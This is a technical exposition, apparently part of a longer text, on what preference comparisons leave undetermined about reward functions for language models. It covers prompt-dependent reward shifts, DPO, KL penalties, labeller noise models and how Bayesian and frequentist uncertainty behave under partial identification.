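A language model's responses are most like whole trajectories. Suppose R and R' both fit unlimited noisy comparisons of whole trajectories from starting states. The argument for single responses then applies to returns, so the return under R equals the return under R' plus a constant k that is the same for every such trajectory.

Now take a state s that the agent can reach in n steps, and consider the ways in which the trajectory could continue from there. All of them share the same first n steps. Subtracting the return of those steps and dividing by γⁿ leaves the return of the continuation alone, and the difference between R and R' must again be the same for every continuation. Call this difference Φ(s). A transition from s to s' earns the return from s minus γ times the return from s', so

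R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping, with Φ equal to k at every starting state. Skalse and colleagues use this argument to prove the result for whole trajectories.

There is only one k because the labellers also compare trajectories that begin in different states. When they compare only trajectories with the same starting state, the rest of the proof still works, but each starting state has its own k, and the data cannot rule out potential shaping with any potential function.

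Preference data for language models are of this kind, since each prompt is a starting state and labellers compare responses to the same prompt. Suppose the shirt responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and two responses to a question about train times have rewards of 5 and 3. Because labellers compare responses only within each prompt, we can add 10 to the shirt rewards, making them 12, 11 and 10, leave the train rewards at 5 and 3, and fit the data equally well. If labellers also compared responses across the two prompts, we would have to add 10 to the train rewards too, making them 15 and 13.

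### The prompt shift as potential shaping

To apply these results, treat the prompt x as the starting state and the whole response y as a single action, after which the task ends. The terminal state has a potential of zero, so the only free potential is the one on the prompt. Setting Φ(x) = −C(x) adds

γ · 0 − Φ(x) = C(x)

to the reward of every response. A prompt shift is therefore potential shaping with a potential on the prompt state only, and it can't change the best policy as long as the task ends with the response. S'-redistribution plays no part here, because every response leads to the same terminal state.

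A language model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The text so far can therefore also be treated as the state, and the next token as the action. Comparisons of whole responses then leave many more potentials undetermined, one for each unfinished text. Without a discount, a potential of 1 on the text that ends with the first sentence adds 1 to the reward for the token that finishes the sentence and subtracts 1 from the reward for the next token. This moves reward between tokens without changing the total for any complete response.

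*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the policy and finds a similar freedom. It shows that if a policy π* is optimal under a penalty of weight α for departing from the reference policy π_ref, then every optimal Q-function, which gives the value of each next token, equals α log(π*/π_ref) plus a function of the text so far. The policy therefore determines how much better one next token is than another, but not the value of the text they both continue.

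### What the penalty changes

With a Kullback-Leibler penalty of weight β, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β). After a prompt shift it becomes

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp((r(x, y) + C(x)) / β) / Σ π_ref(y' | x) exp((r(x, y') + C(x)) / β), with the sum over all responses y'.

The factor exp(C(x) / β) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The shift also preserves the ranking of all other policies, because it raises every policy's objective by the same amount, the average of C(x) over the prompts.

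The converse holds too. If the reference policy gives every response some probability and β is known, then

r(x, y) − r(x, y') = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − β log(π(y' | x) / π_ref(y' | x)),

so the best policy determines every reward gap. Any change other than a prompt shift alters it. The set 2, −100 and 1.9, which was harmless when only the top response mattered, would raise C's probability from 0.090 to 0.475 in the shirt example with β = 1. The penalised objective thus needs every reward gap within a prompt, which is exactly what unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons of all pairs would supply.

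*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) bases a training method, DPO, on this match. The paper defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by a function of the prompt alone. Its first lemma is that equivalent reward functions produce the same preferences under the Bradley-Terry model and under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of several responses. Its second lemma is that they have the same optimal policy under the penalised objective. A developer can therefore use any reward function in the equivalence class.

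DPO chooses a convenient one. Solving the formula for the best policy for r gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that normalises the probabilities. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of every reward gap. DPO therefore puts β log(π/π_ref) in the Bradley-Terry loss where the reward would be, and trains the policy on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every equivalence class.

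In the shirt example, with equal reference probabilities and β = 1, β log Z(x) is 1.31 if the original rewards were 2, 1 and 0, and 11.31 if they were 12, 11 and 10. DPO's implicit rewards for A, B and C are therefore 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31 in both cases. With β = 0.1 they would be 0.11, −0.89 and −1.89. The gap between successive rewards is always 1. DPO's zero point is thus another normalisation, and it changes with β and the reference policy even when labellers' preferences stay the same.

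*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves the same two lemmas for a related objective, which rewards randomness in the policy instead of penalising distance from a reference. In the proof for rankings, the probability of the response at each place is its exponentiated reward divided by the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all the responses still left. Shifting every reward by the same amount multiplies both by the same factor, so the probability doesn't change. A full ranking of nine responses, like those that InstructGPT's labellers produced, therefore gives no more information about the level of the rewards than pairs do.

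Adding C(x) to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can make that policy harder to find in training. Standard policy-gradient methods sample a response and raise or lower its log-probability in proportion to its reward. The changes due to C(x) average to zero over the policy's responses, but they can make each update noisier. *Direct Preference Optimization* notes that omitting the normalising term could give the gradient high variance and make learning unstable. Earlier projects dealt with this by subtracting a baseline, such as the reward of a human-written response to the same prompt.

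### Scale and the model of the labeller

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged when there is no penalty, but it changes the penalised optimum. With β = 1, doubling the shirt rewards to 4, 2 and 0 raises A's probability from 0.665 to 0.867 and lowers C's from 0.090 to 0.016. Halving β instead would have the same effect.

The scale of the fitted rewards comes from the assumed labeller noise, so misjudging the noise changes the policy. If labellers are twice as noisy as the developer assumes, the fitted rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and A's probability falls to 0.506. Halving β would correct this if the noise were the same on every prompt, but no single β corrects every prompt if the noise varies between them.

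*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the earlier framework to such errors. The paper is mainly about learning rewards from behaviour, but its definitions apply to any data source. Suppose the learner assumes that the data come from a function f when they come from another function g. The assumption is robust for a given purpose if every reward function the learner might infer is equivalent to the true one for that purpose. A developer who wants the best response can therefore tolerate misjudging the noise level, since A still comes first, but a developer who trains with a fixed penalty cannot.

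They prove in one lemma that if a data source is exactly as ambiguous as the purpose allows, the learner's model of that source is not robust to any misspecification. Bradley-Terry comparisons of all pairs meet this condition in the penalised case, because the prompt shift is the only change to the reward that they leave undetermined and also the only one that leaves the penalised optimum unchanged. Any error in the assumed noise that changes the fitted reward gaps therefore also changes the trained policy. Some error of this kind is to be expected, but the lemma doesn't determine how large it will be.

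Skalse and Abate also measure the size of an ambiguity. They choose a distance between reward functions and take the diameter of a set of indistinguishable ones, which is the largest distance between any two members (or the limit those distances approach, if there is no largest). For the prompt shift, the diameter depends on the distance chosen. It is infinite if the distance is the largest difference between two functions' scores for any response, because C(x) can be any number, but zero if the distance compares only the reward gaps within each prompt.

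### Tasks that can last longer or shorter

Adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves the best policy unchanged when every task has the same length, but can lead to a much worse policy when the agent influences the length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies labellers who compare trajectory segments with the same number of steps. Under the usual assumption, labellers prefer the segment with the higher total reward, with Bradley-Terry noise.

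In a small grid example, an agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for each step changes it from −1 to +1. When two ten-step segments are compared, both totals rise by 20, so their difference and the predicted preference stay the same. Even unlimited comparisons of this kind can't distinguish the two reward functions. But the best policy changes. Under the original reward, a five-step route to the goal earned −5 and a twenty-step route earned −20, so the shorter route was better. Now they earn 5 and 20, and an agent that never reaches the goal earns even more.

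The telescoping argument explains why adding a constant to the reward can change the best policy. Without a discount, adding 2 to each step counts as potential shaping only if Φ rises by 2 at every step and ends at zero, so a state's potential must be −2 times the number of steps remaining. No single value works if trajectories from that state can take either five steps or twenty. When they all take the same number of steps, the constant is potential shaping and leaves the best policy unchanged. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers commonly force all tasks to have a fixed length.

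The problem also arises in practice. Knox and colleagues report that in grid worlds that end at a goal, the usual model performed catastrophically unless they corrected for it, with both simulated and human preferences. This finding doesn't contradict the result for whole trajectories, where labellers can compare a five-step route with a twenty-step route. The short route's return is 15 higher under one reward function and 15 lower under the other, so the comparison can distinguish them.

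Knox and colleagues observe that the best-known uses of preference learning for language models treat each response as a segment of length one. The policy then receives one reward per prompt, however long the response is, so it can't collect an added constant more often by writing more. But they also point out that the discount factor doesn't affect comparisons of single steps, so such data can't determine how an agent should weigh present rewards against later ones.

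### A coin flip between outcomes

Comparisons that show only which outcome is better, and not by how much, may not determine the best policy. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10 under one reward function and 0, 9 and 10 under another. Labellers who never err would rank the outcomes in the same order under both. Now suppose an agent must choose between the middle outcome for certain and a coin flip between the worst and the best. The coin flip has an expected reward of 5 under both functions, so it is the better choice under the first and the worse choice under the second.

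Knox and colleagues prove that rankings of outcomes may not determine the best policy, using a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to yield −10 or a prize. The risk is worth taking if the prize is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9, yet in both cases labellers always rank the prize above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss. In utility theory, such rankings determine only an ordinal utility function, which gives the order of the outcomes. Weighing risks requires a cardinal one, which also measures how much better one outcome is than another.

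The problem can also arise without chance. In another of their constructions, the agent can leave at once for a heavy penalty or take a longer route with a smaller penalty on each step. Suppose the penalty for leaving at once is 10 and the longer route takes two steps. If each step carries a penalty of 4, the longer route is better, with a total of 8. If each carries a penalty of 6, it is worse, with a total of 12. Labellers who compare single steps and never err prefer the step with the smaller penalty in both cases, so their answers don't show which route is better.

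Asking labellers which of two lotteries over trajectories they prefer can supply the missing information, because they can then say whether the sure middle outcome beats the coin flip. This is why the table lists preferences between lotteries as enough for optimal behaviour. They still don't determine the reward's scale, since multiplying all rewards by 3 changes no choice between lotteries.

If labellers' choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, how often they picked the worse outcome would also reveal the size of the reward gap. With a gap of 1 between the worst and middle outcomes, they would pick the worst one 27 per cent of the time, and with a gap of 9 only about once in 8,100 comparisons. A developer who keeps only the majority choice for each pair loses this information.

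A penalised language-model policy depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards, even when no gambles are involved. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 10, with equal reference probabilities and β = 1. The best policy gives the top response more than 99.9 per cent of the probability. With rewards of 0, 9 and 10, it gives the top response 73 per cent and the middle one 27 per cent. Best-of-n selection would choose the same response in both cases because the ranking is the same.

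Knox and colleagues propose avoiding both kinds of harm by changing the model of the labeller. In their model, labellers judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of optimal ones, rather than by the rewards it collects. A constant that makes lingering optimal then changes which segments have low regret, so comparisons can reveal it. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of all segment pairs of a given length determine the set of optimal policies, even if labellers never err. Their model makes a stronger assumption about people, who must recognise good decisions and prefer a wise gamble that failed to a timid choice that turned out well. In a grid-world delivery task, the regret model predicted crowdworkers' choices better than total reward did, and it led to better policies. The task involved no chance, however, so it did not test how people judge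 gambles.

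## What happens to uncertainty about rewards as comparisons accumulate?

Unlimited comparisons within a prompt determine the gaps between rewards but not their level. A developer with a finite dataset is uncertain about both. Bayesian statistics describes this uncertainty with a probability distribution over reward functions, called the prior before the developer has seen any comparisons and the posterior afterwards. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability of the labellers' choices under each reward function. Even in a very simple example, the posterior variance of each reward levels off well above zero as labellers make more comparisons. It would fall to zero if limited data, the cause that *RewardUQ* gives, were the only source of the uncertainty.

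### Two responses

Suppose labellers compare two responses, A and B, to one prompt. Before seeing any labels, the developer gives their rewards r_A and r_B independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1. We can rewrite the rewards as their average s and their gap d:

s = (r_A + r_B) / 2 and d = r_A − r_B, so r_A = s + d/2 and r_B = s − d/2.

Under the prior, s has variance 1/2 and d has variance 2. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of r_A and r_B, which is zero here. Since s and d are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, and the prior is the product p(s)p(d). The likelihood L(d) depends on the gap alone, so

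p(s, d | data) ∝ p(s) · p(d)L(d).

The factor for s is still the prior, so the developer's beliefs about the average reward do not change, however many comparisons the labellers make.

Beliefs about the gap do change. Suppose the labels split evenly between A and B. Each comparison then adds information of p(1 − p) = 0.25 about d. If we approximate the likelihood by a normal curve, this information adds to the reciprocal of the prior variance, so after n comparisons

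Var(d | data) ≈ 1 / (1/2 + n/4).

Since s and d remain independent, the variance of either reward is 1/2 + Var(d | data)/4.

| Comparisons | Variance of the gap | Variance of each reward | Correlation between the rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.039 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.0040 | 0.501 | 0.996 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.5001 | 0.9996 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

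The first 100 comparisons remove nearly half the variance of each reward, and the next 9,900 remove only another 0.01. The variance of the gap falls by a factor of about 100 over those same 9,900 comparisons.

Two uncertain rewards can have a nearly certain difference because they are correlated. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which after 100 comparisons is 0.510 + 0.510 − 2 × 0.490, or about 0.039. Most of the developer's remaining uncertainty is about how far to shift both rewards up or down together.

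Uneven labels make the variances fall more slowly but don't change their limits. If labellers prefer A 73 per cent of the time, as in the shirt example, each comparison adds 0.197 instead of 0.25 to the precision (inverse variance) of the gap, and the variance of the gap after 100 comparisons is about 0.050. The posterior means of the two rewards approach 0.5 and −0.5, because the prior mean of their average is zero. They approach these values whether the true rewards are 2 and 1 or 12 and 11.

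### More responses and other priors

With m responses to a prompt, each with an independent normal prior of variance 1, every reward is the average r̄ of all m rewards plus that response's lead over the average:

rᵢ = r̄ + (rᵢ − r̄).

The lead is an identified quantity, so its variance falls to zero as comparisons accumulate, provided the comparison graph is connected. The average has a prior variance of 1/m and is independent of all the leads, so its variance stays at 1/m. The variance of each reward therefore falls from 1 towards 1/m. This limit is 0.33 for the three shirt responses and 0.11 for nine responses, the most that InstructGPT's labellers ranked at once.

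Suppose one prompt has two responses, another has ten, and labellers have made so many comparisons that the developer knows every reward gap exactly. The reward variance is still 0.5 for the prompt with two responses and 0.1 for the prompt with ten. Further comparisons of these responses would not reduce either variance, so the remaining variance does not measure how many comparisons are missing.

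The remaining uncertainty depends on which pairs the labellers compare. If they compare A with B and C with D, but never a response from one pair with a response from the other, the variance of each reward falls to 1/2 and no further. The difference between the rewards of A and C then keeps a variance of 1, half its prior variance. Comparisons of B with C would remove this variance and lower the variance of each reward to 1/4, the lowest that comparisons among the four responses can reach.

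Extra responses reduce the variance only because the prior treats rewards as independent draws around a known mean of zero, so the average of many of them is probably close to zero. The same prior makes it very unlikely that every response to a prompt is good. To allow for that, a developer could add a common random term with variance τ² to all the rewards for the prompt. The variance of each reward then approaches τ² + 1/m. With two responses and τ² = 100, it starts at 101 and ends at 100.5, while the variance of the gap falls exactly as in the table.

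The comparisons can't show which of these priors is better. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, calls two priors equivalent if they give the same distribution for the gaps, and proves that equivalent priors assign the same probability to every possible set of results. A developer who compares priors by how well they predicted the data would therefore find a tie between the priors with limits of 0.5 and 100.5. Whelan gives a more extreme example from rating sports teams. One prior is uniform over the teams' strengths and the other over the logarithms of the strengths, which correspond to rewards. As a function of the rewards, the first prior's density grows exponentially with their sum, yet the two priors are equivalent.

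Both of Whelan's uniform priors have infinite total probability, so neither is a proper distribution. With a uniform prior over rewards, the posterior for s stays uniform over the whole real line, so the rewards have no finite variance even when the comparisons determine d almost exactly.

The calculation extends to reward models that share parameters between responses. Some methods in *RewardUQ* start from a normal prior on a reward model's parameters. Suppose the model is linear, r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), and the weights have independent normal priors with variance 1. As comparisons accumulate, the variance of θ shrinks toward zero in directions orthogonal to the null space of Σ, the matrix built from feature differences, but stays at 1 in directions within that null space.

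For the shirt responses, comparisons determine the weights on the steps and the warning, but not the weight on the constant. The reward of A is the sum of all three weights, so its variance falls from 3 to 1, and the variance of B's reward falls from 2 to 1. The reward of C is just the constant's weight, so its variance stays at 1 however many comparisons are made. If the labellers have seen only English responses, and the model has a fourth feature for Spanish, the reward of a Spanish version of C keeps a variance of 2. Comparing Spanish responses with English ones could reduce it to 1.

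### When the prior links the average to the gap

The average and the gap were independent in the two-response example only because of the prior. In general,

p(s, d | data) = p(s | d) · p(d | data).

Comparisons revise the distribution of the gap d, and this can change what the developer believes about the average s. But the conditional distribution p(s | d) stays the same as in the prior, no matter how many comparisons are collected.

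Suppose B is a standard refusal whose reward the developer can guess fairly well, so its prior variance is only 1/4, while A's is still 1. The gap d then has variance 1.25, and its covariance with the average s is 0.375. Once the developer knows d exactly, s has mean 0.3d and variance 0.2. If d is 1, the expected rewards are 0.8 for A and −0.2 for B. The developer attributes most of the gap to A because A's reward was less certain to begin with.

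A colleague who swaps the two prior variances has the same prior for d, so both people predict every comparison identically. But the colleague ends with expected rewards of 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B, and further comparisons of A with B won't bring the two people's estimates closer together.

Gustafson (2011), in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*, rewrites the parameters of a partially identified model as an identified part, which unlimited data would determine, and a remainder, about which the data provide no further information once the identified part is known. In the limit, the posterior puts all its probability on the true value of the identified part, and the distribution of the remainder is its prior conditional on that value. Here the identified part is d and the remainder is s.

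Gustafson uses "indirect learning" for cases in which knowing the identified part narrows the possible range of the rest. For example, if the developer knows that all rewards lie between 0 and 10, a gap of 9 means that A's reward is at least 9 and B's is at most 1. The comparisons give this information about the level only when combined with the assumed scale.

Indirect learning has a limit, which Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, sums up as "no Bayesian free lunch". A proper prior on all the parameters always makes a Bayesian analysis of an unidentified model possible, but some quantities will then have identical priors and posteriors. In the refusal example, one such quantity is 0.2r_A + 0.8r_B, which is independent of d and keeps its prior variance of 0.2 however many comparisons are collected.

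The data can appear to contain information about s itself. Florens and Simoni (2021) show in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* that averaging the likelihood over the identified parameter, using its prior given the unidentified parameter, makes the data informative about the unidentified parameter. For rewards, this means averaging L(d) over p(d | s). This average depends on s whenever the prior links s to d, even though L(d) does not contain s.

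A prior can sometimes identify a parameter that the data alone cannot. Comparisons determine only how far each response's reward is from the average reward. When the rewards of m responses have independent priors with a known mean, the prior also identifies that average as m grows without limit, because the variance of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

Learning the gap between two rewards can even make each reward less certain. *Ranking with multiple types of pairwise comparisons* (2022) gives each competitor's score a logistic prior to keep estimates from becoming extreme, and notes that the scores then need no normalisation because the prior removes their invariance to a shift. A standard logistic distribution has a variance of 3.29. If the rewards of A and B have independent standard logistic priors and unlimited comparisons show a gap of 0, the variance of each reward falls to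 1.29. If the gap is 6, the variance rises slightly, to 3.31. The logistic distribution has heavier tails than the normal, so when the gap is large, it is about equally plausible that A is very good, that B is very bad, or that A is moderately good and B moderately bad.

### Credible intervals and confidence intervals

A 95 per cent credible interval contains a quantity with posterior probability 95 per cent. A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in at least 95 per cent of datasets, whatever that value is. The two usually agree closely in large samples for identified quantities such as the gap, but not for the reward of a single response.

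Under the independent normal priors with variance 1, if unlimited comparisons show that A's reward exceeds B's by 1, the credible interval for A's reward is 0.5 ± 1.39, or −0.89 to 1.89. If the true rewards of A and B are 1 and 0, the interval contains A's reward. If they are 2 and 1, the interval excludes it, and this happens with every large dataset.

Gustafson proves that this is typical. For a fixed true value, the proportion of datasets whose interval contains it tends to either 0 or 100 per cent as the data grow. The proportion equals 95 per cent only on average over true values drawn from the prior. In the example, the interval misses whenever s is more than 1.39 from zero, which has a prior probability of 5 per cent. The label "95 per cent" would therefore be right for a large collection of prompts if their average rewards were distributed like the prior, but comparisons within prompts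 can't show whether they are. An unexpected gap doesn't indicate a miss either, because Gustafson also proves that the prior probability of a miss is the same whatever value an identified quantity takes.

In one of Gustafson's examples, 25 per cent of people test positive for a trait, and the investigator knows only that the test detects at least 70 per cent of those with the trait and gives a negative result to at least 90 per cent of those without it. The true share of people with the trait could be anywhere from 17 to 36 per cent, however many people take the test. Gustafson put uniform priors on the unknowns, simulated samples of up to 20,000 people, and measured how often 90 per cent credible intervals contained the true share. As the samples grew, that rate approached 100 per cent when the true share was 29, 30 or 31 per cent, but fell slowly towards zero when it was 33 or 34 per cent.

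A method for computing 95 per cent confidence intervals must produce intervals that contain the true value at least 95 per cent of the time, for every possible true value, however unlikely. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change labellers' choices, so a method that usually gave a finite interval for A's reward would miss that reward too often if the constant were large enough. The method must therefore give an unbounded set at least 95 per cent of the time.

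The contrast is less extreme when the unidentified quantity has known bounds. Moon and Schorfheide's *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (2012) studies large samples in which the data confine a parameter to a set, called the identified set. It shows that credible sets made up of the most probable values leave out part of the estimated identified set, while confidence sets extend beyond it.

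Suppose again that rewards lie between 0 and 10, and that 100 comparisons give an estimated gap of 1 in A's favour. B's reward is at least 0, so the estimated identified set for A's reward runs from 1 to 10. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.63 to 10. Its lower end is below 1 because the true gap could be smaller than the estimate. With a uniform prior on the two rewards, a central 95 per cent credible interval runs from about 1.2 to 9.8. It excludes values at both ends that fit the comparisons as well as any value it includes.

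Statisticians disagree about how useful it is to rank the values in an identified set by plausibility. Gustafson counts this ranking as a strength of the Bayesian approach and describes Moon and Schorfheide as more cautious. He points out that in his examples the data affect the shape of the final distribution as well as its range. His argument is weaker for rewards with independent normal priors, because the comparisons determine where the distribution of A's reward is centred relative to B's, but the prior alone determines its spread. In *Bayesian inference in partially identified models*, Gustafson treats the usefulness of the ranking as a question for decision theory and investigates how much a distribution over the identified set helps a decision-maker.

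Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the estimated identified set and information about the conditional prior alongside any credible set. A developer following this advice would report the posterior for the gap and, separately, the prior for the average reward.

*Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) shows that a Bayesian analysis of the identified set itself doesn't require a prior on the unidentified part. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) puts a flexible prior on the choice probabilities, which the data do identify, and converts each posterior draw into an identified set. With two responses, A and B, each draw gives a gap d between their rewards, and the identified set consists of all pairs of rewards (c + d, c), where c is any real number. On a graph of A's reward against B's,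 this set is a straight line. More comparisons determine the line's position more precisely, but it remains infinitely long.

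## Is ambiguity that no comparison can remove epistemic uncertainty?

After 10,000 comparisons of two responses, a developer with independent normal priors knows the gap between their rewards almost exactly, yet the variance of each reward is still about 0.5. Whether that remaining variance is epistemic uncertainty depends on the definition. It may count if the term means lack of knowledge and there is a true reward level to know. It doesn't count if the term means uncertainty more comparisons would reduce, or the information the next label would carry about the reward function.

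### Lack of knowledge and reducibility

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes epistemic uncertainty both as uncertainty due to lack of knowledge and as the reducible part of total uncertainty. Its example is someone who doesn't know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. That person may be as unsure as someone predicting a coin toss, but could easily find out the answer.

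A dictionary would settle the matter, but it is a new source of information, and in machine learning "more data" usually means more examples of the kind the model has already seen. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, traces this narrower reading to an influential 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal, which defined epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that enough data would explain away.

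Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask what "reducible" means and answer that the two kinds of uncertainty depend on the learning problem, which includes the inputs, the possible outcomes, the candidate models and the distribution of the data. Changing any of these can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, or the reverse. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss, which is less random to someone who knows the coin's full physical state. Likewise, if a developer records which labeller made each choice, some of the apparent noise may turn out to be a stable difference between labellers. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) adds that reducibility depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge.

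The two descriptions lead to different answers for the prompt shift. A developer who can't tell whether A's reward is 2 or 12 lacks knowledge, if one of those numbers is the true one. But more comparisons within the prompt won't reduce the uncertainty. It isn't aleatoric either, because the shift doesn't vary from one labeller's choice to the next. It therefore doesn't fit a classification in which all uncertainty is either random or reducible by more of the same data.

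*RewardUQ* concludes in an appendix that a reward model contains only epistemic uncertainty, not aleatoric, because in its statistical model the reward function is deterministic and the Bradley-Terry formula accounts for all the randomness in the labels. By that reasoning, uncertainty about the prompt shift is epistemic too. But the framework also attributes epistemic uncertainty to limited preference data, and the shift would remain uncertain even with unlimited data.

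### What the next label would reveal

The same appendix uses another definition, which measures uncertainty through predictions. The entropy of a label that has probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

It is zero when the label is certain and reaches its maximum of log 2, or 0.693, when p is one half. Let Y be the label for a pair of responses and θ the parameters of the reward model. The entropy of the developer's overall prediction then splits into two parts:

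H(Y) = I(Y; θ) + E[H(Y | θ)].

The last term is the average entropy that would remain if the developer knew θ, so it measures aleatoric uncertainty. The term I(Y; θ) is the mutual information between the label and the parameters. It measures how much, on average, seeing the label would reduce uncertainty about the parameters, and many researchers use it to measure epistemic uncertainty.

Now describe the rewards of A and B by their gap d and their average s, as in the posterior calculation. The chain rule for mutual information gives

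I(Y; d, s) = I(Y; d) + I(Y; s | d) = I(Y; d).

Labellers prefer A with probability σ(d), whatever the prompt shift s is. The term I(Y; s | d) is therefore zero under any prior, so the shift adds nothing to the mutual information.

Suppose one developer thinks the rewards of A and B are equally likely to be 2 and 1 or 12 and 11. Another thinks they are equally likely to be 1 and 0 or 0 and 1.

| Equally likely rewards for A and B | Standard deviation of A's reward | Entropy of the label | Aleatoric part | Mutual information |
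| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) or (12, 11) | 5 | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.582 | 0.111 |

The first developer is ten times as uncertain about A's reward, but has no epistemic uncertainty about the label. The second doesn't know which response labellers prefer, so a label would be informative.

*RewardUQ* also gives a version based on variance, in which the epistemic part is the variance of the predicted probability. That part is 0 for the first developer and 0.053 for the second. The prompt shift affects neither version because both concern the label. But the framework's confidence intervals concern the reward of a single response, which the shift does change. A developer who uses the decomposition to interpret those intervals is applying a statement about the label to the reward.

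The two quantities also change differently as data accumulates. Under the normal priors, the mutual information between the rewards and the next label is about 0.005 after 100 evenly split comparisons of A with B, and about 0.00005 after 10,000. The variance of each reward falls only from 0.51 to 0.50 between those two points.

Other measures in Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey lead to the opposite conclusion. The survey treats a flat likelihood as a sign of high epistemic uncertainty, since many parameter values then fit about equally well, and mentions the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix as a possible summary. For the rewards of A and B after n evenly split comparisons, the eigenvalues are 0 and n/2, or 0 and 50 after 100 comparisons. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to shifting both rewards by the same amount. This shift doesn't change the likelihood, so the eigenvalue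 stays at zero however many comparisons are made. A developer who looked only at the smallest eigenvalue would think that the comparisons had provided no information.

*Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, describes two more definitions of epistemic uncertainty. One school equates it with disagreement between plausible models, and another with the size of the set of possible models. These definitions conflict when someone is sure that a parameter is either 0 or 1 but has no idea which. Disagreement is then as large as it can be, but the set contains only two models. For the prompt shift, the choice between these definitions matters less than what counts as a model. After unlimited comparisons, infinitely many reward functions remain, and they disagree by arbitrarily large amounts. But they all imply the same choice probabilities, so if a model is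 defined as a set of choice probabilities, only one remains and there is no disagreement.

The same critique describes a third school, which judges epistemic uncertainty by how well the training data support a prediction. By that standard, predictions for a prompt with a million comparisons are very well supported, even though the comparisons don't narrow down the prompt's reward level at all.

*On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports a proposal to replace the division into two kinds of uncertainty with a spectrum. A spectrum would help with sources that are partly random and partly due to ignorance. It would not by itself classify the prompt shift, because how far the shift can be reduced depends on which data a developer can collect.

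### More data or different data

Young proves that the mutual-information measure and the reducibility definition can contradict each other. In the proof's example, each input is 0 or 1, and a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Labels at input 0 are fair coin tosses unrelated to the bit, and labels at input 1 equal the bit. All the training data come from input 0, but the developer wants to predict a label at input 1.

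The mutual information between the hidden bit and the label at input 1 remains log 2 however many labels the developer collects at input 0. None of this uncertainty is aleatoric, because anyone who knew the bit could predict the label perfectly, so all of it counts as epistemic under this measure. Under the reducibility definition, it isn't epistemic, because more training data at input 0 can't reduce it, although a single label at input 1 would remove it completely.

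A response that labellers have never seen is a similar case. Suppose labellers have compared only A with B, and the developer knows that A's reward is 2 but thinks C's is equally likely to be 0 or 50. The mutual information between C's reward and the next label for A against C is about 0.50, where the maximum is 0.693. A million more comparisons of A with B would not lower this figure, but one or two comparisons of A with C would nearly settle whether C's reward is 0 or 50.

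Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how data are collected, and so divides epistemic uncertainty into two kinds. More of the same data removes sample-reducible uncertainty, while only a change in where the data come from removes mechanism-reducible uncertainty. If the developer keeps comparing only A with B, uncertainty about C's reward is mechanism-reducible.

In practice, the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on how many comparisons can be collected. Young also considers training data in which a small fraction η of inputs come from the informative region. The uncertainty then shrinks, but the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/η. If only one comparison in 10,000 involves C, the first thousand will probably contain no information about it.

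More of the same data can even increase the measure. Young shows that a new observation lowers the mutual information by the information it gives about the unknown, minus the information it would give someone who already knew the label to be predicted. Suppose the unknown is C's reward and the label is the result of A against C. If the rewards have independent priors, a comparison of A with B gives no information about C. But to someone who knew that C had beaten A, learning that A had also beaten B would suggest a higher reward for C. The reduction is therefore negative. Comparing A with B makes a future result between A and C more informative about C, which raises the measured uncertainty. In one of Young's experiments, on a different prediction problem, the measure rose from 0.0115 with two observations to 0.0145 with 32.

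One could reply that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some kind of data. Young accepts that few researchers would defend the narrow reading if asked, but argues that their systems depend on it. For example, an active-learning system that requests more labels from the same source when uncertainty is high is designed on the assumption that those labels will help.

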